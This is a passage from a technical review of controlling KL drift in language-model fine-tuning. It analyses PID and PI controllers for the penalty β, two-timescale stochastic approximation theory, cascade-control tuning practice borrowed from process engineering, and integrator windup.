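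The wide range of workable gains in Safety Gym may also depend on having a single constraint. *LOCU* (2026) reports tests of PID control with several constraints on one policy, using gains similar to those in the robot study. Only integral gains in a narrow range around 0.001 tracked the limits fairly steadily. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also attributes the oscillations to the multiplier's lag, but replaces PID with an observer that estimates the disturbance from the cost readings and cancels it. All of these tests were on costs rather than KL.

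### PID terms on the change in β

The PID terms in the *Pixelis* controller don't do what their names suggest. On each update, the relative change in β is

$$\frac{\beta_{t+1}-\beta_t}{\beta_t} = 0.30\,e_t + 0.05\,I_t + 0.10\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The target is 0.15. The three gains, in order, are $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. The code keeps the running sum $I_t$ between −5 and 5, and β between 0.001 and 100.

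The three terms here set the relative change in the penalty β, whereas in an ordinary PID controller they would set β itself. Their outputs therefore add up in ln β. As a result, the "proportional" term acts as an integral term, the "integral" term as a double integral, and the "derivative" term as a proportional term, because the changes in the error add up to the current error.

The size of each effect depends on the units of the error. The formula measures it in nats, which is the basis for the equivalent gain of 0.045 in the previous section. A note below the formula describes dividing the error by the target in practice, so that the gains suit different base models. These are the changes in β that each term can cause in one update:

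| Term | Acts on ln β as | Error in nats | Error relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proportional" | Integral | −4.5% at zero KL, +7.5% at 0.40 | −30% at zero KL, +50% at 0.40 |
| "Integral" | Double integral | ±25% | ±25% |
| "Derivative" | Proportional | +0.25% | +1.7% |

The derivative figures assume that KL jumps from 0.15 to 0.40 and that the filter passes a tenth of the jump on the first update. KL has no upper limit, so the upward changes from the proportional and derivative terms have no fixed maximum.

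When the error is measured in nats, the double integral can be by far the strongest term. If KL stays at 0.20, the upper edge of the intended range, the running sum reaches its limit of 5 after 100 updates. From then on, it raises β by 25% per update, or tenfold in about ten updates. The sum is still 5 when KL returns to the target, so β keeps rising until KL has been below the target long enough to bring the sum back to zero.

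For a lag of 100, the linear model is stable only if the double-integral gain is at most $K(1+2P)/\tau$, which is 0.0005 when the error is in nats. The rule's equivalent gain is 0.0075, about 16 times too large, and it is still about 14 times too large if the error is divided by the target. The only term that adds friction has an equivalent $P$ of 0.015 or 0.10, compared with 2 in the example above.

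*Pixelis* reports much better behaviour than this predicts, with a rise time under 200 steps and the overshoot below 10% mentioned earlier. It also claims faster settling and less overshoot than "pure proportional updates" when the data shift, but gives no comparison of the two. The published test only compares KL control with no KL control. Over 8,000 test-time learning updates, KL had a median of about 0.16 and a 95th percentile of about 0.19 with control, whereas without it KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed.

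That result supports having a controller, but it doesn't show that these three terms are a good choice. The reference in that phase was also a moving average of the policy, so KL against it reflects recent movement. The figures therefore provide little evidence about holding a fixed distance from a frozen model.

To get PI control in this form, a team can set $K_i$ to zero, divide the error by the target, and treat $K_p$ as K and $K_d$ as P. In the example with P at 2, $K_d$ would then have to be 2, twenty times the published value. The same relabelling applies to the controller in *Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026), which adds PID terms to the previous coefficient in a scheduler for dairy farms.

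### PID control on larger language models

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) made the broadest use of PID control on a language model's KL in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which compared models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. A fixed β gave different KL values at different sizes, so they held KL at 0.15 with a controller adapted from the robot study. Its three terms set β itself, with gains of 5, 0.01 and 50 on errors in nats, and β can't fall below 0.05.

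The proportional term makes most of the adjustment to β. A KL of 0.16 immediately adds 0.05 to β, while the integral term would need 500 updates at the same error to add as much. Since a run lasts about 500 updates at most, the controller is close to a purely proportional one with a floor. Such a controller leaves a lasting error. If a run needed a β of 0.2, KL would have to stay at about 0.19 until the integral term built up.

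The derivative gain is 50, but the code smooths the derivative with a decay of 0.99, so the derivative term equals 0.5 times the gap between the current KL and its moving average. This factor of 0.5 is a tenth of the proportional gain. The term acts only when the gap is positive.

Hollinsworth and colleagues discard negative values after smoothing, because discarding them before smoothing would bias β upward. If each KL reading has an error of 10%, discarding every fall before averaging produces an apparent rise of 0.0085 nats per update even when KL is flat. Multiplied by 50, that rise would add 0.42 to β, eight times its floor.

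They report stable tracking "without oscillation or overshoot" and plot a typical run on a 70-billion-parameter model, in which KL stays close to the target. Compared with the robot tests, this is stronger evidence that a heavily proportional controller can regulate drift in language models. They don't compare the controller with the 2019 rule or remove terms one at a time, so each term's contribution is unknown.

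## Choosing how much slower the outer loop must be

So far the target has stayed fixed while a controller adjusted β. An outer loop that moves the target has to be slower than the inner loop, or it will react to out-of-date results. The theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation explains why a difference in speed helps and, for simple systems, how large it has to be. The evidence is theorems and simplified models, not tests of nested drift controllers.

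### Two coupled updates

The theory concerns two quantities, x and y, that a program updates from noisy measurements. Each update depends on the current value of both:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k\,[f(x_k, y_k) + \text{noise}] \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + b_k\,[g(x_k, y_k) + \text{noise}]$$

The functions f and g give the average direction of each update. The step size $a_k$ is much smaller than $b_k$, so x is the slow variable and y the fast one. In a nested controller, x would be the target and y would stand for β and the policy.

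A program could also solve such a pair with a double loop, which holds x still, updates y until it settles at some value h(x), takes one step in x, and repeats. *Finite-Time Decoupled Convergence in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Han, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the two-timescale method as a single-loop approximation of this procedure. According to *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2004), the drawback of the double loop is that the wait between steps in x has to keep getting longer.

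Using two step sizes avoids the wait. While y settles, x barely moves, so y behaves as if x were fixed. Because y stays close to h(x), x moves in nearly the direction f(x, h(x)), as if y had already settled.

### What happens when the speeds are too close

A two-line example shows how this reasoning can fail:

$$x' = \varepsilon(2x - 3y) \qquad y' = x - y$$

The prime means rate of change, and ε is the speed of x relative to y. There is no noise, and time is measured in units of y's lag.

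If x is frozen, y converges to x, so h(x) = x. Substituting y = x into the first equation gives x' = −εx, which decays to zero for any positive ε, so by this argument the system is always stable.

In fact it is stable only when ε is below 0.5. The term 2x makes x grow, and only −3y pulls it back. If y is far behind x, the pull arrives late and then lasts too long. Solutions of the full system grow or shrink like $e^{st}$, where

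$$s^2 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon = 0$$

| ε | Solutions for s | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.155 and −0.645 | Settles without oscillating |
| 0.3 | −0.2 ± 0.51i | Oscillates, with each peak about 9% of the last |
| 0.5 | ± 0.71i | Oscillates at a constant size |
| 1 | 0.5 ± 0.87i | Each peak is about 38 times the last |

Oscillation begins at an ε of 0.134, well before the system becomes unstable. Making x the fast variable would not help, because x diverges when y is held fixed. So y must be the fast variable, and it must be sufficiently faster than x.

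### The standard theorem

Borkar introduced the two-timescale method in 1997. The usual convergence theorem has six conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes | $\sum a_k = \sum b_k = \infty$, $\ \sum (a_k^2 + b_k^2) < \infty$, $\ a_k/b_k \to 0$ | Steps shrink slowly enough to reach any point and quickly enough for noise to average out, and the slow steps shrink faster |
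| Smoothness | $\lVert f(u) - f(v) \rVert \le L \lVert u - v \rVert$, and the same for g | A small change in x or y causes only a proportionate change in the updates |
| Noise | Mean zero given the past; variance at most $C(1 + \lVert x_k \rVert^2 + \lVert y_k \rVert^2)$ | Measurements are right on average, and their noise doesn't grow too fast |
| Fast stability | $y' = g(x, y)$ leads to $h(x)$ for every fixed x | With the slow variable frozen, the fast one settles |
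| Slow stability | $x' = f(x, h(x))$ leads to $x^*$ | With the fast variable settled, the slow one settles |
| Boundedness | $\sup_k (\lVert x_k \rVert + \lVert y_k \rVert) < \infty$ | Neither variable runs off to infinity |

If they all hold, then with probability one x converges to $x^*$ and y to $h(x^*)$.

When the average updates are linear, with $x' = -(A_{11}x + A_{12}y)$ and $y' = -(A_{21}x + A_{22}y)$, the two stability conditions reduce to requiring that all eigenvalues of $A_{22}$ and of $\Delta = A_{11} - A_{12}A_{22}^{-1}A_{21}$ have positive real parts. In the example, $A_{22}$ and $\Delta$ both equal 1, so the system meets both conditions and would converge under the theorem's shrinking ratio. The failures at 0.5 and 1 come from holding the ratio fixed at too high a value.

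Assuming boundedness is awkward because it is part of what a user wants to know. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, derives it from the other conditions, using an energy function that combines both variables. Vidyasagar also remarks that boundedness doesn't require the ratio of step sizes to shrink. That can't hold for every ratio, because with equal steps of 1/k the x–y example meets the remaining conditions and still grows in proportion to √k. This objection doesn't apply when the ratio shrinks to zero.

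Vidyasagar also allows biased measurements if the bias shrinks fast enough that the sum of step size times bias stays finite. A KL estimate with a permanent offset, such as one from uncorrected top-k sampling, doesn't meet this condition.

### How quickly the errors shrink

In the linear case with independent noise, Konda and Tsitsiklis show that the variance of the error in the slow variable x eventually becomes proportional to x's own step size. This variance is the same as if y solved its equation exactly at every step using noisy measurements, so the noise in y still reaches x. In the example, x receives its own noise minus three times that of y. If the two are independent and equally large, 90% of the noise variance in x comes from y.

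*Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Haque, Khodadadian and Maguluri, 2024) extends this to noise that is correlated from one update to the next. It shows that the mean squared error of the slow variable falls as 1/k and gives the exact constant. In simulations, the error no longer fell at the predicted rate when the fast steps were too large, shrinking more slowly than 1/√k.

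Nonlinear updates are harder to analyse. Doan (2020) proved a rate of $1/k^{2/3}$ in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Convergence and Finite-Time Performance*, and Vidyasagar has since proved rates arbitrarily close to $1/k$. Han and colleagues prove that curvature in the slow update alone can make the slow variable's accuracy depend on the fast step size, probably because the average of a curved f over a fluctuating y differs from its value at the average y. Outer rules with thresholds or clips are nonlinear in this way, so inner-loop noise could shift the target as well as make it fluctuate.

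### How large a fixed ratio can be

These rates describe how errors shrink but don't give a usable ratio. Konda and Tsitsiklis say the right ratio depends on f and g, which are usually unknown. Letting the ratio shrink to zero is the safe choice, because it eventually falls below any limit.

Training code normally keeps the ratio fixed, so someone has to choose it. Haque and colleagues show a simulated linear system that diverges at a badly chosen fixed ratio but would converge with a shrinking one. They also prove that a well-chosen fixed ratio can solve every linear problem that a shrinking one can, and some others.

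Singular perturbation theory, the study of equations with fast and slow parts, provides an explicit limit. Shift the variables so that x settles at zero, and let e = y − h(x) be the distance that y still has to cover. Give each variable an energy that is zero once it has settled. In slow time, where the fast variable's own motion is 1/ε times as quick, the two energies satisfy

$$V_S' \le -c_S \lVert x \rVert^2 + D_3 \lVert x \rVert \lVert e \rVert$$

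$$V_F' \le -\frac{c_F}{\varepsilon} \lVert e \rVert^2 + D_1 \lVert e \rVert^2 + D_2 \lVert x \rVert \lVert e \rVert$$

The constants $c_S$ and $c_F$ measure how strongly each variable returns to its resting point. The D constants measure how much the movement of x and the error in y disturb that return. With the best weighting, the sum of the two energies always falls if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{c_S\, c_F}{c_S D_1 + D_2 D_3}$$

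In the example, with energies $x^2/2$ and $e^2/2$, both c constants are 1, $D_1$ and $D_3$ are 3, and $D_2$ is 1. These values give a limit of 1/6, which is below the true limit of 0.5.

Vidyasagar's printed formula gives 0.75 for the same system when the two energies have equal weight, but the system diverges at that ratio. The error is in the matrix behind the formula, which multiplies $c_F$ by $D_1$ and divides the product by ε. *Fixed-Time Input-to-State Stability for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Composite Lyapunov Functions* (2024) expands the same kind of combined energy, and in that expansion only the fast variable's own restoring term has the factor 1/ε. The mistake shouldn't affect Vidyasagar's convergence result, since there the ratio shrinks to zero.

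Doan also gives an explicit limit on the starting ratio, $\mu_F \mu_G / (2L_G)$, where $\mu_F$ and $\mu_G$ measure how strongly the fast and slow variables return, and $L_G$ measures how sensitive the slow update is to changes in either variable. One step of the proof drops a square, so the denominator should be $2L_G^2$. Multiplying the slow equation in the example by ten confirms this, because it divides the true limit by ten, to 0.05, but leaves the printed bound at 1/6. The corrected bound is 1/18 for the original example and 1/180 for the rescaled one.

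Even the correct limits can be far stricter than necessary, because they are derived as if all coupling were harmful. In the example, the two cross terms have opposite signs and can cancel. Allowing for this raises the limit from 1/6 to 1/3.

The gap is much wider for the KL model from earlier sections. There β is the slow variable, the policy is the fast one, and ε equals the controller's gain K times the policy lag τ. The formula requires Kτ to be below 0.25, or K below 0.0025 at a lag of 100 updates. The loop is stable up to a K of 0.5, 200 times higher. A gain within the formula's limit can still cause oscillation, which starts at a Kτ of 0.125.

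### What changes in a training run

The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many updates with shrinking steps. Fine-tuning breaks its assumptions in several ways.

Controller gains are usually constant, so β and the target never settle at exact values. *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Dotson et al., 2024) shows that with constant steps the two variables converge to a stable joint distribution. The variance of each scales with its own step size, while the average error grows with both step sizes. A slower outer loop therefore makes the target fluctuate less, but it can't remove the bias from the inner loop's step size. Averaging the later values reduces the variance.

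Copying the theorem's shrinking steps would achieve little in a short run. These are the schedules that three of the papers use, with both step sizes starting equal:

| Schedule | Fast step | Slow step | Ratio after 300 updates | Updates until the ratio is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doan | $k^{-2/3}$ | $k^{-1}$ | 0.15 | 8 |
| Haque and colleagues | $k^{-3/4}$ | $k^{-1}$ | 0.24 | 16 |
| Vidyasagar, with an exponent gap of 0.1 | $k^{-0.9}$ | $k^{-1}$ | 0.57 | 1,024 |

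If the slow step started ten times larger than the fast one, even Doan's schedule would need 8,000 updates to bring the slow-to-fast ratio down to 0.5. In a run of a few hundred updates, the starting ratio matters much more than the limit it approaches.

An ever-widening gap between the two time scales isn't always best. *Nonasymptotic CLT and Error Bounds for Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of the average of all the values in a finite run, rather than the last value. The ratio that minimizes this bound stays finite as the run gets longer.

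Many runs also change the ratio in the wrong direction. In the theorem, the slow variable slows down more than the fast one, but a typical training schedule reduces the policy's learning rate and leaves the controller's gain unchanged. If the policy's lag is inversely proportional to its learning rate, the policy responds ten times more slowly 90% of the way through a linear decay to zero than it did at the start. An outer loop that started out five times slower than the policy would by then be twice as fast.

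The rewards also change, so $x^*$ moves, which limits how slow the outer loop can usefully be. A slow loop lags a steadily moving optimum by roughly the optimum's speed multiplied by the loop's time constant, which is the number of updates the loop needs to correct 63% of an error. If the best target rises by 0.001 nats per update and the outer loop's time constant is 500 updates, the target the loop sets will be about half a nat too low.

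A slow controller also does not average out slow changes. In a linear model, Baelde shows that when the constraint level varies slowly enough, the multiplier fully follows the moving optimum, whatever the two step sizes. A change that repeats at certain frequencies can also make the loop resonate, even when the inner and outer loops run at very different speeds.

The last difference is the optimizer. The theorem assumes that each step is proportional to a measured direction, so the steps get smaller as the variable approaches its resting point. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so each weight moves by about the learning rate while its gradient keeps the same sign, however small that gradient is.

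Adam's running averages add variables that also change at their own speeds. At the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, they cover roughly the last 10 and 1,000 updates. Many runs are shorter than 1,000 updates, so the second average could change more slowly than the outer loop. *Gradient Temporal Difference with Momentum* (2021) handles ordinary momentum by adding a third update with its own step size, but none of the theorems above covers Adam. Measured response times, such as the policy lag, are therefore a better guide to the ratio than learning rates.

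### Policy and multiplier speeds in safe-learning code

Convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning usually make the multiplier the slow variable, so that the policy can settle while the price of a violation stays nearly constant. The high default ratios mentioned earlier go the other way. They come from these step sizes, which Baelde looked up in August 2026:

| Codebase | Policy step | Multiplier step | Ratio |
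|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety-starter-agents | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
| OmniSafe | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| Safe-Policy-Optimization | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |

There is a practical motive for a fast multiplier, since a slow one leaves the constraint violated for a long time.

Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds. All three codebases update the multiplier once per batch of experience, while the policy takes many gradient steps on that batch. With 40 policy steps per batch, for example, a ratio of 117 would shrink to about 3.

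The basic theorem doesn't specify which variable should be the fast one, and Baelde notes that Borkar said in 2005 that the policy and multiplier could swap roles. But a multiplier that only accumulates errors doesn't meet the condition for the fast variable. If the policy is frozen with its cost above the limit, the multiplier rises forever or until it reaches a cap, so it doesn't settle at a useful value. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover these defaults under either ordering, although this doesn't mean that they fail.

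The 2019 KL controller of Ziegler and colleagues probably also adjusts β faster than the policy responds. In the KL model, if the policy responded instantly, β would correct 63% of an error in 1/(2K) updates, or 5 updates at their gain of K = 0.1. With a policy lag of 100 updates, β is 20 times faster than the policy. The loop oscillates but still settles, because neither variable grows on its own, unlike x in the example.

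### Three speeds: policy, β and target

The argument extends to three variables. *Gradient Temporal Difference with Momentum* starts its proof with the fastest update, holding the other two frozen, and then moves to the middle and the slowest. For a nested controller this gives three conditions:

1. With β and the target frozen, the policy settles at a steady KL.
2. With the target frozen and the policy settled for each β, β settles where KL equals the target.
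3. With the policy and β both settled, the target settles.

*Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives conditions under which all three variables stay bounded. These conditions apply to the updates at very large values, where constant terms no longer matter, and require each variable in turn to return towards zero. Training with PPO adds a fourth speed, because the critic also learns. Borkar's constrained actor-critic method updates the critic fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier.

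An outer rule can fail the third condition at any speed. Once the policy has settled, reward stops improving, so a rule like SAFE's would tighten its tolerance to its minimum, and slowing the rule down would only delay this.

The second condition assumes that β changes much more slowly than the policy, which is probably not true of the 2019 controller. But the fast variable in the two-timescale theorem can be a vector, so a designer can treat the policy and β as one fast block. Their relative speed can then be anything, as long as the pair settles for each fixed target and the target changes slowly compared with the pair.

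The KL model gives a rough idea of how slow. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that the outer rule knows exactly how far KL is from its best level. On each update it lowers the logarithm of the target by κ times that distance, expressed as a fraction of the best level. Its time constant is then 1/κ updates. With P as the inner loop's proportional gain and s = z − 1, the equation for z from the earlier sections becomes

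$$\tau s^3 + (1 + 2P)s^2 + 2(K + P\kappa)s + 2K\kappa = 0$$

The table shows how many updates a disturbance in the inner loop takes to shrink to 37% of its size, at a policy lag of 100:

| Outer time constant | 2019 rule (K = 0.1, P = 0) | PI control (K = 0.031, P = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Target fixed | 249 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 285 | 40 |
| 500 | 332 | 41 |
| 200 | 674 | 44 |
| 100 | Each swing is about 15% larger than the last | 50 |

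With the 2019 rule, the nested loop becomes unstable when the outer time constant falls below about 126 updates. At 500 updates, five times the policy lag, disturbances last a third longer than with a fixed target, and at 1,000 they last about 14% longer. With PI control, an outer loop as fast as the policy causes few problems. Adding damping to the inner loop therefore improves stability more than slowing the outer loop does, and it takes less time. Industrial engineers' rules of thumb for the speed ratio also assume a well-behaved inner loop.

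Real outer loops receive a worse signal than this model assumes, because it may be delayed or smoothed. If the signal arrives D updates late and the inner loop is quick, a rule of this kind avoids oscillation only when its time constant is at least 2.7D. A delay of 100 updates requires a time constant of about 270 updates. A moving average that takes 100 updates to cover 63% of a change requires an even longer time constant, about 400 updates.

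An outer loop this slow can't finish its correction in a short run. With a time constant of 500 updates, it would make only 45% of the needed correction to the target in a 300-update run, compared with about 98% in a run of 1,950 updates, like the 2019 style runs.

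## Tuning the two loops in order and handling their limits

Process engineers call nested loops cascade control, and they have a standard order for tuning the loops and standard ways to handle a valve or target that reaches its limit. Both should carry over to fine-tuning, but the argument relies on analogy and the KL model from earlier sections, since there seems to be no published test on a language model.

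### A steam-heated tank

Control Engineering's *Fundamentals of cascade control* uses the example of a water tank heated by steam. With a single loop, a controller measures the water temperature and adjusts the steam valve, so it reacts to a drop in steam pressure only once the water has cooled.

In the cascade version, the temperature controller sets a target for the steam flow, and a second controller moves the valve to hold the flow at that target. A pressure drop changes the flow almost immediately, so the second controller can correct the flow before the water cools.

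In fine-tuning, β corresponds to the valve, KL to the steam flow, and the evaluation score to the water temperature. The match isn't perfect, because a valve changes the steam flow almost at once, whereas the policy takes time to respond to a new β.

How much the second loop helps depends on where a disturbance enters. Franks and Worley (1956), in *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control*, simulated control with and without the second loop on an analog computer and scored each by its accumulated error, weighting late errors more heavily. The cascade scored up to 2,000 times better for disturbances on the steam side and three to five times better for changes in the final target. An unlucky seed or a shift in reward scale is like a steam-side disturbance, because it shows up in KL. A retrained reward model may also change how much drift is safe, and only the outer loop can correct for that.

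### Tuning from the inside out

Control Guru, a training site for process engineers, gives the usual procedure. With the outer controller off, the engineer makes a step change in the valve position and tunes the inner controller from the recorded response. The engineer then leaves the inner loop running with fixed settings, steps its target, and tunes the outer controller from the second response. MathWorks' *Designing Cascade Control System with PI Controllers* follows the same order in software.

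A fine-tuning team could do it like this:

1. Hold β constant until KL is fairly steady, then save a checkpoint and continue it in two branches, one with the same β and one with β multiplied by 1.5. Comparing the branches removes the slow rise in KL that would have happened anyway. (A plant engineer can't do this.)
2. Read off the gain and the lag. Suppose KL ends at 0.20 in the first branch and 0.09 in the second. The gain G is then $\ln(0.20/0.09)/\ln 1.5$, or about 2. The lag is the number of updates KL takes to complete 63% of the change on a log scale, which here means reaching 0.12.
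3. Choose the inner controller's settings, switch it on and check that KL settles at the target.
4. Step the target, for example from 0.20 to 0.30. Record how long KL takes to follow, and how far and how fast the evaluation score responds.
5. Tune the outer rule from that second response, and only then let it move the target.

The step has to be large enough to distinguish from the noise. *Five Rules*, a tip sheet for control engineers, recommends a step at least five times the noise band. If KL readings scatter over a band 10% wide, the step should change KL by about half, which requires changing β by a factor of about 1.4 when G is 2.

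For step 3, Skogestad, in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, gives a tuning rule that many plants use. Applied to the PI controller that sets ln β from the relative error, it becomes

$$P = \frac{\tau}{G(\tau_c + \theta)} \qquad K = \frac{P}{\min(\tau,\ 4(\tau_c + \theta))}$$

Here θ is the delay before KL starts to respond, and $\tau_c$, which should be at least θ, is the time constant the team wants for the closed loop. With a G of 2, a lag of 100 updates, a delay of 5 and a $\tau_c$ of 20, the rule gives P = 2 and K = 0.02. In the KL model these settings don't cause oscillation.

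A full step test on such a slow policy would take about 400 updates, but the formula for P uses only the ratio G/τ, which is the initial slope of the response, so the first 30 updates or so give a rough value. For very slow policies, the formula for K doesn't need the lag either.

The outer loop also needs a suitable quantity to control. Skogestad warns against holding a variable at a set value if it peaks at the best operating point. An evaluation score that rises and then falls with drift is such a variable. If the desired score is above the peak, the outer loop can never reach it and will keep moving the target. If the desired score is below the peak, two KL values produce it, and around one of them the loop's corrections have the wrong sign. The slope of the score with respect to the target, which should be zero, is a better quantity to control, but it is hard to estimate from a few noisy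 evaluations. Keeping entropy above a minimum is easier, provided entropy falls steadily as drift grows.

Once the inner loop is running, the outer controller acts on the policy only through it, so changing the inner settings changes the process that the team tuned the outer controller for. Suppose the inner loop has a P of 2, a lag of 100 and a settling time of about 230 updates, and the team makes the outer loop four times slower. If someone then lowers P to 1 to reduce jitter in β, the inner loop takes about 390 updates to settle, by the figures in the earlier section on control terms. The outer loop is then only 2.4 times slower than the inner one, even though its own settings have not changed. A new learning rate, batch size or KL filter can have the same effect, so the team should repeat steps 4 and 5 after any of these changes.

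### How much faster the inner loop should be

Most recommendations are for the inner loop to be 3 to 10 times faster than the outer one. Control Engineering puts the minimum at three or four times, so that the inner loop has time to correct its own disturbances before they affect the outer loop. *Five Rules* and Chemical Processing's *Consider Cascade Control* say at least five. Siemens recommends about ten for good isolation from disturbances. MathWorks' *Tuning Multiloop Control Systems* also uses ten, though it tunes both loops together instead of in sequence.

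Skogestad recommends a ratio of 4 to 10 between the closed-loop time constants and gives two arguments for the lower end. A simple inner loop completes 98% of its response in four time constants, so it has practically settled before the outer loop moves much. The second argument is about oscillation. If both loops behave as simple first-order systems, with time constants $\tau_1$ for the outer and $\tau_2$ for the inner, their combined motion follows

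$$\tau_1 \tau_2 s^2 + \tau_1 s + 1 = 0$$

When $\tau_1/\tau_2$ is at least 4, the solutions are real and the loops don't oscillate. At 3 or less, the loops begin to resonate. The upper end of the range leaves room for error, because if the process responds more weakly than expected, the inner loop slows and the ratio falls.

*Tuning of cascade control systems* (Vassnes, 2024), a master's thesis supervised by Skogestad, tested the range in simulation. Vassnes tuned controllers for a tank and valve, then ran them on 36 variants with different gains and delays. The best ratio was between 5.5 and 14, depending on the system, when the valve's gain could fall to a quarter of its expected value, and between 8 and 19 when it could fall to a tenth. With a tank that settles by itself, the best ratio was between 2.9 and 8.1. Vassnes concludes that 5 is a better minimum than 4 and that 10 is sometimes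 too low. An outer loop that was too fast also worsened control much more than one that was too slow.

In the two-answer model from the earlier sections, G falls from 1.9 to 0.5 as β goes from 2 to 0.25, which is close to the case with a quarter of the gain. A target that moves over a wide range can therefore slow the inner loop considerably.

In Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips*, the columnist Greg McMillan says that falling below the minimum in the "unofficial" rule of four makes errors larger but need not cause oscillation, as long as the engineer tunes the inner loop faster and the outer loop slower. Franks and Worley's results support him. For changes in the final target, their cascade had its greatest advantage, a factor of five, when the two processes had equal lags.

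McMillan and Skogestad disagree less than they seem to. McMillan is discussing processes that are naturally too similar in speed, and slowing the outer controller restores the ratio between the closed-loop speeds, which is the ratio Skogestad uses. The outer loop then takes longer to adjust, which is a bigger problem for a training run than for a plant that runs for years.

### How many target changes fit in a run

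If the outer loop is 3 to 10 times slower than the inner loop, each full correction of the target takes 3 to 10 times the inner loop's settling time. The settling times below come from the KL model.

| Inner loop | Settling time | One outer correction | Corrections in 2,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 5, integral only | About 60 | 180–600 | 3–11 |
| Lag 100, integral only | About 1,170 | 3,500–11,700 | At most one, unfinished |
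| Lag 100, PI with P = 2 | About 230 | 690–2,300 | At most 2 |
| Lag 100, proportional only with P = 2 | About 80 | 240–800 | 2–8 |

This budget also applies to an outer rule that adjusts the target slightly on every update, because its small steps add up to the same number of full corrections.

The last row follows Control Guru, which recommends a purely proportional inner controller when the inner process isn't at least three times faster than the whole process. Integral action takes time to remove the last of the error, which hardly matters in a cascade because the outer loop moves the target until the final result is right. In the KL model with P at 2, raising the target from 0.20 to 0.30 takes KL to about 0.28. The controller of Hollinsworth and colleagues is already close to purely proportional, although its target was fixed.

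If the budget allows only one or two corrections, a fixed target is probably better. Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) likewise recommends dropping the outer loop and controlling the jacket temperature in small bioreactors where the heating jacket holds about as much liquid as the vessel and the growing cells disturb the temperature only slowly.

### Limits and windup

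Tuning doesn't help while a valve is fully open. Franks and Worley simulated a start-up in which the target changed by 70% of full scale. The cascade did no better than a single loop because the valve was at its limit most of the time.

The valve's behavior as it leaves its limit depends on the controller. If the running sum in an integral controller keeps changing while the output is stuck, which is called windup, the controller must undo all of that change before its output moves again.

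In this example, a controller with a KL target of 0.20 adds 0.1 times the error to its requested β on each update. The code never applies a β below 0.05. KL stays at 0.10 for 25 updates, then jumps to 0.30. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume it stays there regardless of β.

| Update | KL | Requested β, no protection | Applied β, no protection | Applied β, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
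| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Without protection, β stays at its minimum for 20 updates after KL rises above the target. The protected controller applies the limit to both the stored value and the output, so it raises β on the next update.

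According to Skogestad, limiting the stored value this way is enough for most loops. Rules that multiply the previous β or add to it, such as the 2019 rule, get this protection automatically if the code stores β after applying the limits.

Another method is to freeze the sum while the output is out of range. *ControlVAE* (2020) does this for variational autoencoders, networks that learn compressed representations of data and whose loss includes a KL term weighted by its own β. The printed algorithm updates the sum only if the previous β was within its limits, inclusive. If the code has already clipped that β, the test always passes and the sum never freezes, so the test should use the unclipped value. It should also freeze the sum only when the error would push β further out of range. Otherwise, the controller may be unable to bring β back.

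*DynamicVAE* (2020) uses a similar test at the lower limit, but the test is harmless there because the update rule adds each change to the clipped β.

Skogestad prefers a third method, tracking, which pulls the sum back towards a value that matches the output. With $u = \ln\beta$, the sum $I$ follows

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + K e_t + \frac{u_t^{\text{applied}} - u_t^{\text{requested}}}{T_{\text{track}}}$$

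The last term is zero while β is within its limits. A common choice for the tracking time $T_{\text{track}}$ is P/K or half of that, which is 50 to 100 updates for the settings above. If the tracking time is too short, noise in the proportional term can move β off its limit too early.

A small integral gain also limits windup. With the gains of Hollinsworth and colleagues, 50 updates at an average of 0.075 nats below target would lower β by less than 0.04. An error of 0.0075 nats above target would be enough for the proportional term to offset that drop.

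The outer loop can wind up even when its own output is within limits. Suppose β is at its minimum and KL is stuck at 0.25 with a target of 0.30. Raising the target has no effect, but the outer rule may keep raising it, to 0.40 and then 0.60. If further drift later increases the policy's reward, KL can climb to 0.60 before the inner loop raises β. The outer rule should therefore stop raising the target while β is at its minimum, and stop lowering it while β is at its maximum.

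Control Global recommends a more general fix called external reset feedback, in which the outer controller's integral term uses the measured inner variable instead of the last target the controller set. The target then can't get far ahead of the measured KL. In the version Skogestad describes, the outer controller switches to the measured value only when the inner output is at a limit, so it doesn't react to the inner loop's normal delay in following a target.

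The limits on β should be wide enough to reach every KL target the target's own limits allow. If KL is inversely proportional to the square of β, a target range of 0.1 to 0.6, as in SAFE, requires β to vary by a factor of about 2.4, and by more if it must also follow changes in the reward.

A controller can also lose its influence over KL while β is well within its limits. During test-time learning, *Pixelis* removes the reward gradient for queries where the model's sampled answers disagree too much, leaving only the KL penalty active. If this happened to most queries in a batch, KL would fall at any positive β, and the controller would keep lowering β. The paper doesn't report this problem, but pausing the sum for such batches would prevent it.

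### How fast the target may move

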